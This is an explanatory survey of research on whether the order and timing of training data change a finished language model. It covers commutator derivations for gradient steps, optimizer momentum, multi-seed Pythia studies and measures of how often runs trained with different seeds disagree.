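# How the Order and Timing of Training Data Change the Finished Model

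## What it means to say that training data determines behavior

A language model gets its abilities and habits from examples, mostly stretches of text, that a training program presents in sequence. Developers choose the examples, and either choose when each one appears or leave that to chance. Researchers who study data order ask whether changing the timing of the same examples changes the finished model.

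James Betker argued in a short blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), that models with enough parameters, trained long enough on the same dataset, all converge to the same point. On this view, a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", so architecture, optimizer and other training settings make no difference to it. The timing of the data would also matter little.

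Betker's post is based on experience and reports no experiments or measurements. Betker had spent almost a year training many generative models at OpenAI and was struck by how similar the results were. Both comparisons in the post concern image generators. Convolutional networks and transformers, which have quite different designs, produced the same images once they were large enough. So did diffusion, which removes noise from a whole image in stages, and autoregressive sampling, which builds an image piece by piece. Betker was well placed to observe this, so the impression has some value, but it concerns architecture, and the post does not mention the order of training data.

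The meaning of the claim also depends on the word "dataset". If it means the collection of training examples, counting repetitions but ignoring sequence, then "nothing else" rules out order as well as architecture. The claim is less interesting if "dataset" includes the sequence, because no order effect could then disprove it, so the narrower sense is the one worth testing.

### Steps, shuffles and phases

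A neural network computes its output from parameters, numbers that training adjusts. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples and measures the model's error on them, the loss. It then works out the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Finally it moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

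new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. It usually changes during a run, so the same example can change the model by very different amounts depending on when it appears.

A shuffle puts the examples in random order, usually so that each comes up once per pass through the data. A number called the seed determines the order, so the same seed gives the same shuffle. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an ordinary case. Its training run starts from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved after 1.9 million steps. The run goes through 576 data files in the order that seed 42 produces, while the learning rate falls linearly from about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. With seed 43 the dataset would be the same, but a file that came last, when the learning rate was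 near zero, might come first, when it was highest.

Most optimizers keep a running average of recent gradients, so each step depends partly on earlier batches. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026), a survey of how training depends on its own history, calculates how fast this dependence fades. If the average keeps a fraction β of its old value at each step, a gradient's influence on the average halves after log 0.5 / log β steps, which is about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and about 693 for β = 0.999. Both are short compared with a run of 1.9 million steps. An order effect that outlasts a gradient's influence on the average must be stored in the parameters themselves.

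Developers train large models in phases, each with its own data, objective or learning rate, rather than in one shuffled pass through a single body of text. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the training settings for a 16-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker AMD.

| Phase | What the model trains on | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
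| Midtraining | about 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and reasoning | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | about 194 billion tokens rich in long documents, then about 20 billion weighted to mathematics and code | 2 × 10⁻⁴, then 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.9 million example conversations | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Preference optimization | 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
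| Reinforcement learning | the model's own answers to 29,800 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the first three phases, the model learns to predict the next token. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference optimization makes the better answer of each pair more probable relative to the worse one, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and strengthens whatever led to high scores. The learning rate for preference optimization peaks at one five-thousandth of the pretraining rate. Within pretraining, the rate climbs for 2,000 steps, stays flat for most of the run, and drops to a tenth of its peak during the final phase, called annealing. Moving an example from one phase to another therefore changes the data around it, the learning rate, and often the training objective.

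Developers have to choose which phase to put an example in, because the phases overlap in content. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, mix instructions and written-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. Liu and colleagues put text in the style of fine-tuning data into pretraining. Developers also order the later phases differently. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, had reinforcement learning before preference optimization and a further alignment phase at the end. One line of OLMo 3 models goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

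*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) represents the finished model as nested functions, with post-training applied to the result of midtraining, midtraining to the result of pretraining, and pretraining to random starting weights. This notation does not guarantee that moving data from an earlier stage to a later one would produce the same model. Betker's claim, applied to a current model, implies that the move would make no difference, which is much more than a year of watching image generators converge can support.

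### Three versions of the claim

"Behavior", like "dataset", is a loose term. It can refer to a model's average performance, its responses to individual inputs, or how it acts in new situations and under further training. A dataset might determine one of these without determining the others.

The weakest reading is that two models trained on the same examples should have about the same average performance, as measured by loss on new text and benchmark scores. Betker's comparisons are closest to this reading, since they concern a model's typical output.

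The claim that the dataset determines a model's response to each input is stronger than the claim that it determines overall accuracy. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, illustrate the difference with two copies of one model fine-tuned with different seeds. Each copy answers 60% of the test questions correctly, but their predictions agree on only 20%. This is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy, because two models that each get six questions in ten right must both be right on at least two. Comparing accuracies would not reveal the disagreement, so Zhou and colleagues measure consistency, the share of inputs on which two models give the same prediction. They also use a stricter variant that counts only shared predictions that are correct. Consistency is the relevant measure for a patient whose diagnosis depends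 on which copy the hospital installed.

The most demanding reading of the claim that training data determines behavior covers how the model behaves on inputs unlike the training data and after further training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training examples but is kept back for testing. Which of these models training produces may then depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed. Held-out data can't distinguish the models because it resembles the data they were all trained on. D'Amour and colleagues instead use stress tests, which compare subgroups, shift the kind of input, or alter one feature of an input and check whether the output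 changes when it should not.

Two networks with different parameters can compute identical outputs, yet fine-tuning them on the same data can make them behave differently. Even a perfect stress test of a model's current behavior therefore can't fully show how easily further training would change that behavior.

Two training runs can end with the same benchmark score even if the resulting models respond differently to individual inputs. A matching score therefore supports the mildest reading but is weak evidence for anything stronger. None of the readings can hold exactly. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis point out that common training software is not perfectly repeatable even with every seed fixed. Researchers can still determine how large a difference is compared with the ordinary variation between runs, and whether it lasts.

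### The Bayesian baseline

There is a kind of learner for which order provably makes no difference. A Bayesian learner holds a set of hypotheses, each with a probability, and multiplies each probability by how well that hypothesis predicted the latest observation. Suppose that it also treats its observations as exchangeable, which means that any reordering of them is as probable as any other:

p(z₁, …, zₙ) = p(z_σ(1), …, z_σ(n)) for every permutation σ

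Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a trial of a headache drug with 100 patients. Each patient either recovers within four hours or does not, and the order in which the doctors see them carries no information about the drug. By a theorem of de Finetti, treating a sequence as exchangeable comes to the same thing, under mild conditions, as treating it as independent draws from some distribution whose parameter θ is unknown. The learner's final beliefs are then

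p(θ | z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ p(θ) × p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ)

and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla (2024), in *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble*, prove the result in just this way for whole tasks: whatever order the tasks come in, the learner ends with the same beliefs and has forgotten nothing.

For example, a learner might know that a coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and start by treating the two as equally likely. If it sees a head and then a tail, the probability that the coin is fair falls to 2/5 and then rises to 4/7. If it sees the tail first, the probability rises to 2/3 and then falls to 4/7, so the order affects the learner's intermediate belief but not its final one.

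In this sense, an order effect is a departure that needs explaining, but the baseline holds only under some conditions. It assumes exchangeability, which is a bad assumption for some data. For example, a learner who reads ten years of news may be right to trust the latest report of who holds an office. The result also applies to ordinary Bayesian updating, not to every respectable rule. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) notes that Jeffrey's rule, which handles uncertain evidence, does in general depend on order. Even when order has no effect, the ideal learner's final state depends on the prior p(θ) as well as the data, so it is too strong to say that the data and "nothing else" determine it.

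A neural network departs from the ideal because it carries forward one setting of its parameters rather than a probability for every hypothesis. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Forgetting is Everywhere* by fitting a straight line to four data points presented in different orders. The exact Bayesian learner ends in the same state each time, but gradient descent does not. Neither does an approximate Bayesian learner whose simplified beliefs ignore correlations between the parameters. This last result suggests that order dependence can arise whenever a learner compresses what it has seen before moving on, not only with gradient descent.

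The immediate reason that data order affects gradient descent is that its steps do not commute. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) explains that each step shifts the point at which the next gradient is taken. Curriculum learning presents examples in a deliberate order, such as easy to hard, in the hope of producing a better model. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) observes that this method generally relies on training being sensitive to order.

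The baseline predicts that order has no effect, and it doesn't estimate the size of the effect in a real network. Researchers still dispute whether the effect is large enough to call the training of large models path-dependent, meaning that the result depends on the course of training as well as on the contents of the dataset.

### Matched comparisons

To measure the departure, researchers need to compare two or more runs that differ only in the order or timing of their data, with the same examples, number of repetitions, starting weights and optimizer settings. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis find that the literature rarely isolates one cause in this way, and they propose a design that would. A researcher trains one run up to a chosen step and saves its full state, including the weights, optimizer averages and position in the data. To test the effect of order, the researcher then trains two copies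 from that point, giving them the same batches in different sequences over a set window before training both to the end. Comparing their outputs just after the window and again at the end, over several seeds, separates a temporary effect from a lasting one. After the window, the copies may draw their data in different random orders, which adds noise to the final gap between them, so the average over pairs is much more informative than any single gap.

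Experiments fail to meet this standard in a few familiar ways, the most common of which is probably unequal data. A researcher testing whether early exposure to some material helps may add it to pretraining and also keep it in fine-tuning. The model then sees more of the material, so any gain may come from quantity rather than timing. Removing the material from fine-tuning equalizes the amount but can leave one run with more training steps than the other, or with more steps at a high learning rate.

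If one model learns French and then chemistry, and another learns chemistry and then French, the first will tend to score higher on a chemistry test because it studied chemistry most recently. This recency effect is a real effect of order, but it may disappear after a little more training on anything else. Giving both models the same final phase of training shows whether the earlier order had a lasting effect.

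Running each condition only once is the cheapest shortcut and the one that most weakens evidence for small effects, because two runs with identical data schedules still differ if their seeds do. Zhou and colleagues cite a review by Steven Bethard of 85 papers in computational linguistics, 24 of which used one fixed seed. Large models are expensive to train, which is a fair reason to run each condition once, but a one-point difference between two single runs is still hard to attribute to any cause.

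Runs can also be mismatched in less visible ways. Sorting a corpus by difficulty moves whole sources earlier or later, because sources differ in difficulty; *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own experiments. Optimizer averages may be kept or reset at a phase boundary, and two runs that treat them differently differ in more than data order. The OLMo 2 run with seed 42 loaded the averages along with the weights, whereas Liu and colleagues reset them for long-context extension.

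In reinforcement learning, researchers cannot strictly match the training data of two models, even if they use the same prompts and scoring rule, because each model trains on answers it has just written. A change in the earlier phases therefore changes the examples used in this one.

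## Why two training steps do not commute

The smallest matched comparison of data order has two training steps. Two copies of a model start from the same parameters. One takes a step on dataset A and then a step on dataset B, while the other takes a step on B and then a step on A. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) derives how far apart the copies end up and uses the result to predict which order is better for a third dataset, without training in either order.

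### The gap between the two endpoints

The derivation uses two quantities for each dataset. For dataset A, the gradient g_A is the slope of the loss on A. The Hessian H_A is the curvature of the same loss, a table of how each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes.

Write θ for the starting parameters and η for the learning rate. A step on A moves the model to θ − η g_A. The second step uses B's gradient at this new point, which is approximately

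g_B − η H_B g_A

so the two steps together lead to

θ_AB ≈ θ − η g_A − η (g_B − η H_B g_A) = θ − η (g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

Swapping the letters gives the other endpoint:

θ_BA ≈ θ − η (g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B

Both endpoints contain the same sum of gradients, and a sum does not depend on order. Only the last terms differ, which leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA = η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + terms in η³ and higher

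Mathematicians call the expression in parentheses a commutator or Lie bracket. It is zero if A and B are the same. Dherin derived it for two successive batches in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (2023), and expects it to be small when both batches come from the same source and large when the data changes sharply. Because of the factor η², halving the learning rate cuts the gap to about a quarter but only halves the distance the model travels.

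The bracket also gives an exact condition for order not to matter. If the brackets between all data sources were zero everywhere, the result of training in very small steps would depend only on how much of each source the model had seen (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025, *Commute Your Domains*). Betker's claim would then hold as far as order is concerned. Rukhovich and colleagues say that real networks do not meet this condition, citing catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on something new loses performance on what it learned before.

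The formula is accurate for short steps. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, compared it with the measured gap in small image classifiers. The two agreed to within 1% at learning rates of 0.01 and below, but at 0.1 the error reached 12% in one network. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, tested nine language models of up to 7 billion parameters and found a median ratio of measured to predicted gap of 1.002. *Commutator Memory* (2026) uses the bracket to identify which order produced each of two given endpoints, and is right 91.7% of the time across four language models.

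### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter t, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Loss A is (t − 1)²/2, with its minimum at 1. Loss B is (t + 1)², with its minimum at −1. The gradients are t − 1 and 2(t + 1), and the Hessians are 1 and 2.

| Order | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0 | 0.1 | −0.12 |
| B then A | 0 | −0.2 | −0.08 |

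The formula gives 0.1² × (2 × (−1) − 1 × 2) = −0.04, exactly the gap between the endpoints. There are no higher-order terms here because each loss has constant curvature.

If both runs keep alternating between A and B at this learning rate, the gap grows. The run that ends each pass on B settles at −3/7, and the run that ends each pass on A settles at −2/7. The sum of the two losses is lowest at −1/3, between these two points. A constant learning rate of 0.01 shrinks the final gap from about 0.14 to about 0.013.

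A decaying learning rate eventually closes the gap between the two runs. If the rate is 1/10 on the first pass, 1/11 on the second and so on, the gap rises to about 0.09 by the sixth pass, then falls to 0.018 after 100 passes and 0.002 after 1,000, as both runs approach −1/3. If the rate decays too fast, the runs stall before reaching that value. The order effect in this example therefore comes from stopping early, while the learning rate is still large enough for the latest step to affect the result noticeably.

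This argument assumes that the loss is convex, which here means shaped like a single bowl. *The Order Is The Message* states that order doesn't affect the final solution of a convex problem, but that a neural network's loss has many valleys, and the order of the data can affect which one a run ends up in. The argument also assumes that training alternates between A and B, since training to convergence on A and then on B would end at B's minimum.

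*How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (Dherin, Avelin and colleagues, 2025) studies training at a constant learning rate. Near a minimum, each step shrinks the influence of earlier batches. For the simplest bowl-shaped loss with a learning rate of 0.1, that influence shrinks by a tenth per step, so the first of 50 batches ends up with about half a percent of the influence of the last. The newest batch always has its full influence, so the parameters keep moving around a set of nearby solutions without settling. The last few batches largely determine which of these solutions the developer saves.

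To show that this comes from the order of the updates, Dherin and colleagues reverse it. Whenever a new batch arrives, they go back to the starting parameters and apply every batch so far, newest first, so that the first batch always comes last. Near a minimum, this procedure provably converges to a single point. In practice, it made the training of an image classifier visibly steadier over 2,000 steps. When they reset the starting point at step 1,000 to the parameters the procedure had reached, it converged to a different point with a different test accuracy, and ordinary training seemed to wander between the two. The computation required grows with the square of the number of batches, so the procedure is useful as a demonstration but impractical for training. To second order in the learning rate, the two procedures differ by η² times the sum of the brackets over all pairs of batches, but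 Dherin and colleagues add that the higher-order terms seem to matter too.

### Predicting the better order

A gap between two sets of parameters matters to a user only if it changes performance on something. Let E be a target dataset and g_E the gradient of its loss. For a small gap, the difference in target loss is approximately the gap projected onto this gradient:

L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) ≈ η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

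The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. The result is zero if the gap is in a direction that doesn't affect the target, however large the gap is. If the result is negative, A then B gives the lower loss on E.

In the one-parameter example, take loss A as the target. Its gradient at 0 is −1, so the predicted difference is 0.01 × (−1) × (−4) = 0.04, and B then A should give the lower loss. It does, and the actual difference is 0.044. Sweeney improves the estimate by measuring the target's gradient at θ − η(g_A + g_B), the point that both orders would reach if each step used its gradient from the starting point. Here that point is −0.1, where the gradient is −1.1, and the prediction becomes exactly 0.044.

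The full Hessian of a billion-parameter model would have 10¹⁸ entries, but the formula requires only the Hessian's product with one vector, which takes about as much compute as two gradients. Sweeney could therefore run hundreds of trials, each with two source datasets and a target. In each trial, Sweeney trained the model in both orders on the same batches and compared the losses on held-out target data. Sweeney computed the score from measurements at the start and did not update it, however long training lasted.

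The instruction-tuning trials trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on example answers, with each task category, such as summarization, as a dataset. The preference-training trials trained the same model on subsets of a collection of ranked answers. A longer series trained Llama-3.2-1B to predict text from 17 sources, such as patents, court opinions and code.

| Setting | Trials | 1 step per dataset | 20 steps | 50 steps |
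|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 480 | 98.1% | 73.1% | not tested |
| Preference training | 356 | 98.9% | 72.2% | not tested |
| Text prediction (Llama) | 1,020 | 93.0% | 81.5% | 65.3% |

The percentages are shares of correct predictions, and guessing would score 50%. Three source datasets allow six possible schedules. Adding up the pairwise scores found the best schedule in 87.5% of 200 trials, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing.

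Part of this success can be matched without the bracket by a simple recency rule, which puts last the dataset whose gradient points more closely in the target's direction. On 204 of the Llama trials, this rule was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the bracket. Recency accounts for much of what is predictable about order, but curvature adds a good deal.

These numbers are impressive, but the claim they support is very local. In the main language-model experiments, Sweeney trained only two weight matrices in the last layer, 1 to 2% of the parameters. A wider test on the last eight layers still reached 80.9% accuracy. The longest runs had 100 updates, and by the end accuracy had fallen most of the way to chance. Order may still have mattered at that point, since the decline shows only that measurements taken at the start no longer predicted its effects well.

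The percentages also measure only how often the formula correctly predicts which order gives the lower target loss, regardless of how much the two orders differ. In these trials the difference was often tiny. For Llama-3.2-1B with one step per dataset at a learning rate of 0.001, it averaged 0.0003. The formula also estimates the size of the difference, but an accuracy of 98% doesn't show that a developer would notice it.

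In a stricter test, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated the bracket on one sample of data, ran the two orders on a second, and measured the effect on a third. The bracket failed to predict that effect. It seems to describe very well how particular batches interact, but it is less clear whether it describes how whole datasets do.

Rukhovich and colleagues had used the same projected bracket a year earlier in a more realistic setting, pretraining a small GPT-2 model on English and Russian. From each of four checkpoints, they trained for 4,000 steps with extra text in one language, then 4,000 with extra text in the other, keeping the totals equal. Compared with using an even mixture throughout, this changed the loss on each language, which was around 3, by between 0.004 and 0.035. The bracket correctly predicted the direction of the change at three of the four checkpoints. However, the model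 generally did better on whichever language it saw more of at the end, so the recency rule would have predicted the direction at least as well.

Dherin was originally interested in the bracket because of a conjectured link with forgetting. Kwapong tested the link by training small networks on one image task and then on another for several hundred steps. When a network had learned the first task well, the size of the bracket early in the second task was a fairly good guide to which runs would show the largest effect of order on the first task, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.83 (1 would be a perfect ranking). When the network had only half learned the first task, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.29.

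The same calculation works for single examples. *the training example lie bracket*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, computes the bracket for pairs of training examples in a working network. The post starts from the ideal learner of the previous section, for which order makes no difference, and uses the bracket to measure how far a network departs from that ideal. The network's loss function made some poor probabilistic assumptions, and the features they affected tended to have larger brackets. The post suggests that the poor assumptions caused the larger brackets, but this is a hypothesis drawn from one network. If it is right, a large bracket could point to places where the training objective misdescribes the data. The post also suggests using the bracket to study the order of post-training phases, which would mean extending it from two examples to thousands of steps.

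### Momentum and Adam

The derivation assumes that each step depends only on the current parameters and the current batch. This does not hold for optimizers that keep a running average of gradients. In the simplest kind, momentum, the average m gives older gradients exponentially less weight, as *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (2025) describes:

new m = β × old m + (1 − β) × gradient

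The parameters then move along m instead of along the latest gradient.

Momentum can reverse the effect of order. In the one-parameter example, with β set to 0.9 and m starting at zero, A then B ends at −0.0012 and B then A ends at −0.0278. A then B therefore ends further right than B then A, whereas without momentum it ended further left. The first gradient moves the parameter twice because it remains in the average at the second step, while the second gradient moves it only once. The two gradients therefore have unequal weight, and their contributions do not cancel when the orders are compared.

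*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that with momentum the gap is generally proportional to η, not η². The same holds for AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models. AdamW combines momentum with a running average of squared gradients, which it uses to scale each parameter's step. It also shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, so old updates fade. With β = 0.9 and a window of 16 steps, momentum applies 0.815 of the first gradient's update by the end of the window, but only 0.100 of the last one's. Much of this imbalance is temporary, because the rest of a late gradient's update is applied in the following steps, and new shuffles can average out what remains.

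The bracket score for plain gradient steps therefore does badly with AdamW. In 1,020 Llama trials, it was right 57.1% of the time at 20 steps per dataset and 46.7% at 50. A version adapted to Adam reached only 59.6% at 10 steps. This is probably the most serious limit on Sweeney's method, since developers rarely train language models with plain gradient steps.

Order effects under AdamW can still be large enough to reverse a comparison between two data mixtures. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split evenly and the other 70 to 30, with 25 shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate, the average losses of the two mixtures differed by 0.0013, while the standard deviation between shuffles of the same mixture was 0.0042. Comparing one run from each mixture would have contradicted the average result 43.7% of the time. By Sweeney's formula,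 reliably comparing two mixtures this close would take about 170 shuffles of each.

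## One corpus shuffled many ways

The direct way to learn how the order of a whole corpus affects a model is to train the same model on it many times, with a new shuffle each time. A formula for two training steps isn't enough to predict the effect. *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, used this method with Pythia, a family of open language models with public training data. It added 45 new models to five existing ones, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run takes 143,000 steps through the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens, and uses the same settings. Only the seed changes, and it determines both the starting weights and the shuffle.

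The ten runs of each size generally ended with very similar accuracy. To find exceptions, van der Wal and colleagues used four multiple-choice and word-prediction tests on which every model beats chance, and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. They flagged two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters (seeds 3 and 4), and in both the training loss had suddenly spiked. Among the other 48, the final scores alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer one seed to another. This supports the weakest form of Betker's claim, which concerns average performance.

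The runs also developed on much the same timetable. At every size, accuracy began to rise at about step 1,000. By about step 10,000, simple classifiers could read parts of speech and similar linguistic information from most of the models' internal representations nearly as well as at the end of training.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found a similar regularity across different network designs. They trained a transformer, a state-space model (Mamba) and a recurrent network (RWKV) on web text for 4,000 steps, with six seeds each. For a given seed, all three designs saw the same sequences at the same steps. At each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues compared the models' probabilities for about 78,000 words with those of n-gram models, which predict a word by counting how often it follows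 the few words before it. Every design's predictions first resembled word frequencies, then counts of word pairs, then counts of longer sequences. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from different models had a correlation of at least 0.93, across both designs and seeds. This fits Betker's impression of image generators.

A correlation of 0.93 is easier to reach than it sounds, because any competent model gives "the" a higher probability than "walrus" in most contexts. Michaelov and colleagues show that word frequency, n-gram counts and similarity of meaning to the context explain up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. Two models can match on all of these and still give the highest probability to different answers on a four-choice question.

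### The runs that went wrong

The seeds of the two failed runs at 410 million parameters changed the starting weights as well as the data order, so the failures don't show that some shuffles are bad. The four smaller models trained normally with the same seeds, 3 and 4, so the seeds alone were not enough to cause a failure.

To see where the failed runs diverged from the others, van der Wal and colleagues used a method from *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The method computes 14 statistics of the parameters at each checkpoint, such as their average size, and fits a hidden Markov model that sorts the checkpoints into a small number of states. The sequence of states roughly summarizes the run. The stable runs moved through the states in order, while the two failed runs went back to earlier states. The failed runs departed from the usual sequence long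 before their scores fell, but this is not much use as an early warning, since the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final score reliably.

Hu and colleagues found that sensitivity to the random seed depends heavily on the network. They trained an image classifier 40 times on the same photographs, and all 40 runs took the same path. They then removed batch normalization and residual connections, two standard components that stabilize training, and trained it 40 more times on those photographs. This time the runs split into two paths near the start. Runs on the faster path took about 3,500 steps to converge on average, and runs on the slower path took about 7,300. How much a dataset determines the course of training therefore depends on the architecture, which is some evidence against the view that "nothing else" besides the dataset matters.

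### Different answers at the same accuracy

To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two models agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, κ measures how well each run agrees with the seed 0 run of the same size. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement peaks at about 0.7 near step 1,000, falls to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stays there until the end of training.

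If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%. A κ of 0.5 then means that two models agree on 62.5% of the questions, and the seed changes the answer to the other 37.5%.

This figure overstates the differences in what the models learned, because small models often guess. Suppose every run knew the same half of the answers and guessed the rest at random. Two runs would agree on the half they knew and on a quarter of the half they guessed, which again makes 62.5% and a κ of 0.5. The measured agreement therefore doesn't show that different shuffles teach different facts. High agreement can also be misleading. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arose because all the models at first chose the same wrong answers. Still, users receive the guesses too, so a κ of 0.5 is evidence against the claim that the dataset determines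 the response to each input.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, had studied the same question in image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train tens of thousands of times. Jordan trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 60,000 seeds. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on 10,000 test images, and the best beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other. Their seeds had helped them with particular images but had hardly made them better at recognizing images in general.

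The reason is that the networks' errors were almost independent of one another. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If getting one right had no bearing on getting the other right, 21.97% should have classified both correctly. The actual share was 21.83%. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, then independence predicts that the variance of the test error over n images will be

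(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)]

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Only the small excess reflects real differences in quality, and Jordan uses it to estimate how much accuracy would vary between seeds with unlimited test images.

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
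| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derives a rule of thumb that the variance on a test of n items is roughly the error rate divided by 2n. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 items, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points, so two equally good models can easily differ by a point.

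The last two rows of the table concern BERT, an older language model that developers usually fine-tuned for one task at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it 2,100 times on four tasks, using one random seed for the data order and another for the starting weights of the final layer. The two seeds contributed about equally to the variation in performance, and on a given dataset some orders were consistently better than others. Dodge and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning many times and keeping the best run. By Jordan's estimates, this makes sense for BERT-large, whose runs genuinely differ in quality, but for BERT-base it mostly selects runs that happened to do well on the questions used to choose among them.

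Seeds also matter more when the test data differs in kind from the training data. Among 1,000 networks that Jordan trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. D'Amour and colleagues warned that models that perform equally well on familiar inputs can perform differently on unfamiliar ones. The PolyPythias runs also vary a good deal on tests of gender bias, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models.

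There is a good case that seed variance is mostly harmless, but only for fully trained models, familiar inputs and average scores. Even there, individual answers vary. Earlier studies that Jordan cites found that two image classifiers disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong. In the guessing example, too, the models are wrong on 37.5% of the questions and disagree on 37.5%. If this holds for language models more generally, disagreement between seeds should shrink as accuracy rises.

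### Diverging while improving

A tiny change in probability can flip a multiple-choice answer, so answers are a coarse way to compare models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compare the full set of probabilities for the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a context in which one model gives token s the probability p(s) and the other gives it q(s), the divergence is

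KL(p‖q) = sum over all tokens s of p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s))

This measure is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues average it over pairs of runs from five PolyPythias seeds, using 4,662 contexts from held-out text.

The divergence goes through four phases. Until about step 16, all the models give every token nearly the same probability, so they hardly change relative to one another. From then until step 256, they learn how common each token is and become very similar. Then, until about step 2,000, they begin to use context and diverge sharply. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, but the smallest do not, and finish about as far apart as they began.

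Every model's predictions keep improving during the sharp divergence. The models had all been making the same crude prediction and are now correcting it in different ways, so they move closer to the real distribution of text but further from one another. A falling loss is therefore not evidence that two runs are converging on the same model.

The differences are largest for rare tokens and for content words such as nouns and verbs. On rare tokens, the finished models differ more than the untrained ones, which agree only because none of them has learned anything. The models are much more alike on function words such as "the" and "of", which make up a large part of any text and so dominate an average over all tokens.

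The trend with size best supports Betker, since it suggests that models far larger than 410 million parameters may converge further. However, that prediction extrapolates from five small sizes. Fehlauer and colleagues also included seed 3, one of the two failed runs at 410 million parameters, which may make models of that size look less alike than they usually are.

### Separating order from starting weights

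The main PolyPythias runs change the starting weights along with the shuffle, so they can't show how much of the variation comes from order. Their training examples also differ slightly, even though the text is the same, because the training software shuffles whole documents and then cuts the resulting stream into sequences of 2,049 tokens. With another seed, a document may be cut in a different place and share its sequence with different documents.

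The release includes six more runs of the 160-million-parameter model. According to their labels, three change only the data order and three change only the starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, checked the labels against the saved checkpoints and found that neither set quite matches its label.

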